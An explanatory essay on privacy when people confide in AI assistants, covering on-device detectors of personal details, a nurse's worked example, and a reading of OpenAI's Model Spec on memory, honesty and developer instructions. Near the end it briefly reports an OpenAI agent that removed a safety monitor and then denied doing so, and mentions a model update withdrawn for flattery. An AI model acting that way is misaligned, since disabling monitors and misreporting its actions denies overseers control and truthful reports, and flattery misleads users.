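A detector has to read the whole message, including everything the user might decide to remove. One version of Rescriber used GPT-4o, so OpenAI received the original text, including the details the tool was meant to hide from it. A participant worried about "offsetting the privacy concern away from ChatGPT onto this extension". If a hospital installed such a tool on its computers, the tool could give the employer another way to read what the nurse wrote.

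Running the detector on the user's own device avoids this, but the smaller model that Zhou and colleagues tested for that purpose missed more. They compared three detectors on 240 sample texts:

| Detector | Flagged details that were correct | Personal details it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, which can run on a laptop | 94% | 63% |
| Presidio, an older type of software | 69% | 68% |

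The more personal details a message contains, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If a message contains five, and the detector's chance of finding each is independent of the others, GPT-4o would find all five about 53% of the time and Llama about 10%. Small models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current detector would probably do better.

Users may not notice the difference between the GPT-4o and Llama versions. They removed an average of 8.0 details with the first and 4.1 with the second, but did not rate them significantly differently. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real difference in opinion, but people also have no easy way to see what a detector has overlooked. The students' panel included a note that it might not catch everything, but this did little to make them check for themselves.

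#### Suggestions that come too late

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the edits protected people from the researchers who would read the final transcript, but not from OpenAI. Its models conducted the interview, so OpenAI had already received the original answers and could keep them for up to 30 days.

An assistant can suggest safer wording in its reply to help the user keep a detail out of a letter, or out of a chat they are about to share. Like a late warning, this can't keep the detail from the company, which has already received it.

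#### Delay in a crisis

Someone who has taken an overdose shouldn't have to deal with a panel about identifying details, and someone in less immediate danger may give up if prompted to reconsider.

A detector that misses names will sometimes miss emergencies too, so it is safer to design for those failures than to rely on switching off friction in emergencies. A timer like the one in the Facebook trial sends the message after ten seconds unless the user cancels it, so a person in crisis who does nothing is delayed only briefly. If the software uses a confirmation panel instead, that person's message may never be sent. The software can also show emergency contacts while the message waits.

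Rewriting can also be dangerous because it can remove details the assistant needs. If the software changes "30 tablets" to "some medication", the assistant may not recognize an overdose, and without the user's country it may suggest the wrong crisis line. Tools should therefore not change doses, symptoms or times in medical messages unless the user chooses to.

### The nurse's message in two versions

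Suppose the nurse has typed this but not yet sent it:

"I'm a nurse on the cardiac ward at Lakeside Hospital in Ohio. I missed my shifts on March 3, 9 and 10, and I've been drinking before work. Please write to my manager, Dana Ruiz, about the missed shifts."

The message combines a request for a letter with a problem that the letter doesn't need to mention. For the letter, she could send:

"Please write a short letter to MANAGER apologizing for missing my shifts on DATE 1, DATE 2 and DATE 3. Don't give a reason."

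For advice, she could start a separate chat:

"I'm a nurse in Ohio. I've been having about eight drinks a day for six months, sometimes before work, and I get shaky if I go a day without one. I want to stop. Is it safe to stop suddenly, and can I get treatment without losing my license?"

| Detail | In the letter request | In the request for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's name | Placeholder, which her device restores | Omitted |
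| Dates of the missed shifts | Placeholders, which her device restores | Omitted |
| Hospital and ward | Omitted | Omitted |
| Occupation | Omitted | Kept, because some programs are specifically for nurses |
| State | Omitted | Kept, because licensing rules vary by state |
| Drinking | Omitted | Kept, with the amount, duration and symptoms added |

The letter still includes everything she wanted in it. It also contains no false excuse, though a tool might have added one by replacing the drinking with something like the flu.

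She reveals more about her drinking in the request for advice than she did in the original message. Shakiness after a day without alcohol can be a sign of withdrawal, so an assistant that has been told about it can tell her to get medical help before she stops drinking. She should probably ask for the advice first, because it could change what she wants to tell her manager.

Neither Rescriber nor the students' panel would propose this split, since both replace details within a single message. To propose it, a tool would have to identify the two tasks in the message and work out what each one needs. Nezhad and colleagues suggest that a small model on the user's device could do this analysis, but they haven't built one.

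The split also fails if the assistant's memory links the two chats, so she should turn memory off for the second one. She can safely use her hospital account to ask for the letter, because her manager already knows about the missed shifts. She should use a personal account on her own device to ask for the advice, because the hospital could otherwise trace the request to her even without her name in it.

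## What published model specifications ask of an assistant

Software on the nurse's phone can edit her message before she sends it, but the assistant has to respond to whatever it receives. Its developer decides how it should respond, and some developers publish these decisions in a model specification. This section analyzes the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec in detail. Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and virtue and less on rules of action, according to Mowshowitz, so it may lead to different answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

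### Five values and five levels of authority

OpenAI now organizes the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's explanation of each:

- **Faithfulness to human intent** means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. OpenAI calls this the foundation of its approach.
- **Harm minimization** means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
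- **Honesty and transparency** mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- **Human agency** means leaving people better able to make sense of their situation, decide what to do and do it.
- **Care** means considering everyone the model's work affects, keeping to social and professional norms, and producing reliable work.

Care and faithfulness to the user's intent can conflict. Care extends to the nurse's patients, so the assistant has a reason to mention the danger of working after drinking, even though she only asked for a letter. Faithfulness to her intent is a reason to write the letter without dwelling on the subject.

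When instructions conflict, GPT (OpenAI's name for the model throughout the new version) follows a chain of command. Each principle in the document has one of five levels of authority, which a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes:

| Level of a principle | Who or what can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | Only OpenAI, which may vary these principles by product or by the user's age |
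| Developer | The developer |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user |
| Guideline | The context alone, if it is clear enough |

A developer here is a business or programmer that builds a product on OpenAI's model. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and OpenAI's root and system rules outrank both.

A request can implicitly override a rule at the last level, but only an explicit instruction can change one at the level above. Asking GPT to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly sets aside a guideline against swearing. In its March 2026 post about an earlier version, OpenAI placed truthfulness at the higher of these two levels, and Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially unchanged in October. So if the nurse writes as though nobody will ever read the chat, GPT can't take her tone as permission to act as if that were true.

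OpenAI's stated opposition to paternalism has broadened since 2025. In the October 2025 version of its model specification, OpenAI (2025) said it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". Its concern was about imposing rules that users can't easily change. In the new version, OpenAI keeps that preference and also opposes paternalism in individual replies. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks "paternalism or worse".

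### What GPT may do with what it remembers

A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories, earlier conversations, files and other context. It matters for candor because a confession can affect conversations long afterward. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the basic rule that GPT "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". GPT should weigh the benefit of using a detail against the risk that it is out of date, has been misread, or will reach the wrong audience.

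Suppose the nurse comes back a month later and asks GPT what to cook for a dinner party. GPT has no good reason to bring up her drinking then, but it would have one if she asked about a new sleeping pill.

GPT also has to separate what a user said from what it inferred. The nurse said she had been drinking before work, but not that she was dependent on alcohol or is still drinking, and GPT shouldn't treat either as something she told it. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants such assumptions to be visible and easy to change, so that personalization doesn't steer people's choices without their noticing.

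An assistant could give users a kind of privacy notice by mentioning what it remembers about them. If GPT says "You mentioned last month that you'd been drinking before work. Is that still the case?", the nurse learns that the service kept her remark, but not whether any person can read it. She may not learn even that the remark was kept, because according to Mowshowitz, GPT should work context into its answers silently or naturally when possible. But if she asks how GPT used information about her, it should answer fully and accurately.

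#### The pregnancy example

OpenAI also asks GPT to respect contextual integrity, which ties privacy to the norms of the setting where someone shared the information. As Cornelißen explains, something that belongs in a private answer may be out of place in an email or a Slack message. In the Model Spec's example, a user who earlier told GPT about her pregnancy asks for a draft for her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

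This supports leaving the drinking out of the nurse's letter unless she wants it there. Her case is harder than the pregnancy example, though. The pregnancy came up in another conversation, but the nurse mentioned her drinking in the same message as the missed shifts it may explain, so she may want her manager to know. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and that criticism could apply to the pregnancy example.

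GPT could draft the letter without giving a reason and ask whether she wants to include one. Cornelißen reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, OpenAI wants GPT to state its assumption or ask instead of deciding silently.

These rules govern what GPT writes. They can't stop a hospital administrator from opening the original chat.

### The angry email

In the passage most relevant to extra candor, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants GPT to consider how someone's wishes might change if they had more relevant information, noticed a consequence they had missed, or got "an opportunity to think more deliberately". For instance, a user might regret sending an angry email. When appropriate, GPT can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but if it predicts that she will change her mind, it can't act as though she already has.

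People may regret confiding in a machine much as they regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise doubts about the email before the user sends it, but by the time GPT reads a confession, the company has received it too. The passage therefore applies mostly to what the user does after disclosing something.

#### A warning

A warning about who can read the chat fits the passage well. It gives the nurse relevant information about a consequence she may have overlooked and leaves the decision to her. The passage more clearly permits a warning than requires one, since OpenAI writes that GPT "can" raise these considerations "when appropriate". Mowshowitz summarizes another part of the document as a stronger instruction, that GPT should check when it expects that someone might not endorse a request on reflection. But that part is about requests, and the nurse may not regret asking for a letter.

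OpenAI also limits how GPT should deliver a warning. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT must not turn a request for help into a lecture the user didn't want. In an example from OpenAI's March 2026 post, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the reply that breaks the rules makes the user work through ethical questions before getting any help. A reply to the nurse that opened with a paragraph on oversharing would have the same fault, but one that included a sentence about the hospital's access alongside the draft would not.

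#### A pause

In OpenAI's clearest example of a pause, a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. GPT would break the rules by ordering immediately, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little before deciding.

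The lava cake user had asked for this kind of interference. If the nurse had once told GPT to stop her from discussing her health on her work account, a similar question would be appropriate now. Without such a request, the example gives GPT little reason to interfere.

A pause is easier to justify when GPT is about to act. Cornelißen describes another example, in which GPT pays a user's bills automatically but checks first if a payee's bank details have changed. By the same reasoning, a GPT agent with access to the nurse's email should check with her before sending her manager a letter that mentions drinking, unless she has already made clear that she wants this. It should also be careful where it saves the draft. OpenAI requires "explicit and specific" permission (in the Japanese report's wording) for side effects that burden a user much more than the request would naturally imply. Saving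 the letter in a folder the whole ward can open would be a serious side effect of this kind.

None of this supports a delay on every message. A ten-second timer would also be a feature of the app, so the Model Spec wouldn't normally cover it.

#### An unrequested rewrite

Suppose the nurse writes, "Tell Dana that I've been drinking before work and I'm getting help." GPT predicts that she will regret this and changes the message to "I've been dealing with a health problem." The angry-email passage rules this out, because GPT has acted on a decision the nurse hasn't made. The change also conflicts with a rule Cornelißen reports, that preferences GPT infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

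GPT could write the letter as the nurse asked, point out that her manager might have to report the drinking, and offer a vaguer version so that she can compare the two and choose. If she hasn't said whether the letter should mention drinking, leaving it out isn't a rewrite, because GPT has to draft the letter either with or without it.

The passage could even be a reason to avoid a rewrite that improves her privacy without weakening the letter. If GPT silently replaced her hospital's name with a placeholder, she might not notice until her manager received the letter. She would probably accept the change if asked, so GPT has good reason to propose it openly.

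### Three conversations about privacy

An assistant deceives the nurse if it tells her "this is just between us" when her hospital can read the chat. If it never mentions the hospital, it hasn't said anything false, but it may have failed to tell her something she needed to know. The duty not to deceive is narrower than a duty to volunteer information, and how much GPT should volunteer depends on what the nurse says.

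#### She asks whether the chat is private

The duty not to deceive matters most here. GPT can't give her a comforting yes unless it has grounds for one, and it can't make unsupported statements about what the service has stored or deleted. If she asks it to erase the remark about drinking, it can't reply "Done" unless it knows the remark was erased.

A flat no can be misleading too, since it may suggest that someone is reading along. Honesty in OpenAI's sense includes uncertainty, so GPT should separate what it knows from what it doesn't. It could answer:

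"I can't see who has access to this account. The company that runs it may keep a copy of our chat, and if this is a work account, your employer may be able to read it."

OpenAI's rules forbid GPT to invent an answer, but how many possible readers to mention is a matter of judgment. Her question was general, but she has just disclosed something that could lead to her losing a job, so the answer should mention the employer even if it leaves out the courts.

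GPT might also reply only that it takes her privacy seriously. That would accurately describe OpenAI's stated commitments, and she would probably take it as a yes. If GPT chose those words for that reason, it would be deceiving her without saying anything false.

#### She says that it is private

Now suppose she doesn't ask, but writes, "At least nobody will ever see this." GPT can't agree with her. If it ignores the remark and carries on warmly with the letter, every sentence it writes might be true, but she will reasonably take that as agreement because she has told GPT what she is relying on.

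OpenAI's guidance supports correcting her for other reasons. The mistake affects a decision she is making, so the correction is relevant information in the sense of the angry-email passage. Correcting her also helps her understand her situation and choose for herself, which is how OpenAI defines human agency.

GPT can't vouch for what she said, and that is enough reason to correct her, even without information about who can read the chat. It can say "I can't promise that," which is accurate on nearly any account, and add what she should check.

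Some mistakes aren't worth correcting. A user who says that nobody will see his banana bread recipe has probably made the same error as the nurse, but a reply about administrator access would baffle him. GPT has to judge whether the belief matters to what the person is doing. It should correct the nurse without waiting for her to ask.

#### She says nothing about it

If the nurse mentions her drinking and asks for the letter, GPT doesn't know whether she is fully aware of the hospital's access or has never thought about it. GPT can help her without saying anything false, so any duty to warn her has to come mainly from agency, care and faithfulness to what she would want.

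The duty not to deceive has some bearing here. Suppose GPT knows that the hospital reads these chats but doesn't tell the user because she would stop talking if she found out. Its silence is then meant to keep her mistaken about who reads them, which comes close to deception. It would be different if GPT said nothing because the subject didn't seem relevant.

OpenAI's principles leave most of this case to judgment, and whether GPT warns the nurse should depend on what it knows about the account. If GPT knows from its background instructions that the hospital's administrators can read the chats, a one-sentence warning is well justified. If the instructions don't identify the account, a conditional warning is defensible, and so is giving no warning when she has given no sign of being at work. The rule against unwanted lectures counts against warning everyone just to be safe.

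### When the business and the user want different things

Suppose the hospital builds its own assistant for staff on OpenAI's model. The hospital is then the developer, and its instructions outrank the nurse's. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that users may not know about a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer.

It still gave developers broad latitude, on the assumption that those who "impose overly restrictive rules on end users" would lose out in an open market. That argument is reasonable for restaurant booking apps but weak for the nurse, who didn't choose the hospital's assistant and can't compare its hidden instructions with a competitor's.

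#### "Don't discuss data handling"

A hospital could have a respectable reason for this instruction, such as not wanting a chatbot to make mistakes about medical records law. GPT can obey and still be honest. If the nurse asks whether the chat is private, GPT can say that it can't discuss how the service handles data and suggest asking the IT department. If she says, wrongly, that nobody will ever see the chat, GPT can reply that it can't confirm that.

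OpenAI wants GPT to interpret developers' instructions as it does users', by considering what the developer would want on reflection. A hospital that banned the topic to avoid bad legal advice presumably didn't mean for its assistant to agree with false statements. But GPT has to be as careful in guessing what the hospital wants as in guessing what the nurse wants. It can't fully explain the hospital's monitoring on the assumption that the hospital would secretly be glad.

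The advice to raise overlooked consequences matters most when the nurse doesn't know to ask about them. Constantin reports that most rules in the Model Spec are defaults that users and developers can change. If this advice is one of those defaults, a business such as the hospital can turn off an unprompted warning about its own access more easily than it can make GPT lie.

#### "Find out as much as you can"

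The hospital might instead tell GPT to collect as much information as it can about employees' health. An occupational health service would have good reason to ask a nurse how much she drinks, but a manager looking for grounds to dismiss her might ask the same question, and GPT may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

OpenAI's red-line principles apply to every use of its models. In the October 2025 wording, the company will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or to undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles haven't changed. An assistant that feigned sympathy so that the hospital could collect confessions from its staff would plausibly violate them, but one that asked direct questions and said who would see the answers would not.

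Most real products will fall between these. A wellness app, for example, may earn more when its users confide more. OpenAI has said it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time spent that does the user no good. That commitment covers OpenAI's own intentions and doesn't clearly prevent another business from writing instructions with revenue in mind.

#### "Tell staff their chats are confidential"

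The levels of authority are awkward if the hospital orders GPT to lie. OpenAI's March 2026 post treats truthfulness as a user-level default, and the October 2025 version of the Model Spec let users *or developers* explicitly override such defaults. Taken alone, those two statements would let the hospital have GPT promise confidentiality while managers read every chat.

The better reading is that GPT should refuse, because a false promise that leads people to incriminate themselves is hard to distinguish from manipulation and undermines OpenAI's commitment to safeguarding people's privacy when they use AI. Mowshowitz also notes that the new version puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of root-level rules. A root-level rule against false assurances of privacy would make the answer clearer than these general commitments do.

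#### Personal and workplace accounts

The hospital could gain some of this power through a ChatGPT subscription, without building anything. OpenAI makes additional promises for the products it offers directly to consumers, including that it will be transparent about the important rules behind the model's behavior. In the October 2025 version, it encouraged developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but didn't require them to, "as it may not make sense in all cases". It added that people can always get a transparent experience from its consumer products.

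The nurse therefore has weaker assurances about the assistant's behavior on a hospital account, where her employer is also most likely to read what she writes. She can benefit from the consumer promises only if she knows the two accounts differ.

### How well models follow the guidance

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec but says that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing models against their developers' published specifications, also describes significant gaps between models' behavior and those specifications. One of its examples is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the model too flattering. A model trained to please is poorly suited to telling the nurse that she is wrong about her privacy.

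OpenAI has released a test suite, Model Spec Evals, designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of scenarios. The company found that its models had improved broadly over time. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules, though OpenAI thinks this part is small.

Testing many behaviors with a few scenarios each is a sensible way to spot large failures, but it provides little information about any one behavior. If a model wrongly reassures users about privacy 30% of the time, and a suite tests this with three independent scenarios, the model would pass all three about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With 100 scenarios, it would fail about 30, and the problem would be obvious.

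OpenAI explains the gaps by saying that training can't cover every situation and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Privacy answers might go wrong in the same ways. A model might learn a good reply to "Is this chat private?" but fail to correct the nurse's passing remark that nobody will see the chat, because the remark doesn't look like a question about privacy.

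A model's false statements about its own actions are a related danger. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it, although the setting was very different from a chat about missed shifts.

Overall compliance scores don't show how an assistant would treat the nurse. A more informative test would give a model the same sensitive message under different conditions. The user could ask about privacy, state a false belief about it or not mention it. The background instructions could describe a personal account, a work account or neither. The business could give no instruction about data handling, forbid the topic or tell the model to lie. Testing all 27 combinations with 100 wordings of the message each would produce 2,700 replies.

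The testers should count false reassurances separately from needless warnings. An assistant that warned every user about every possible reader would never give false reassurance, so a combined score could make it look better than one that warned only the people who needed it.
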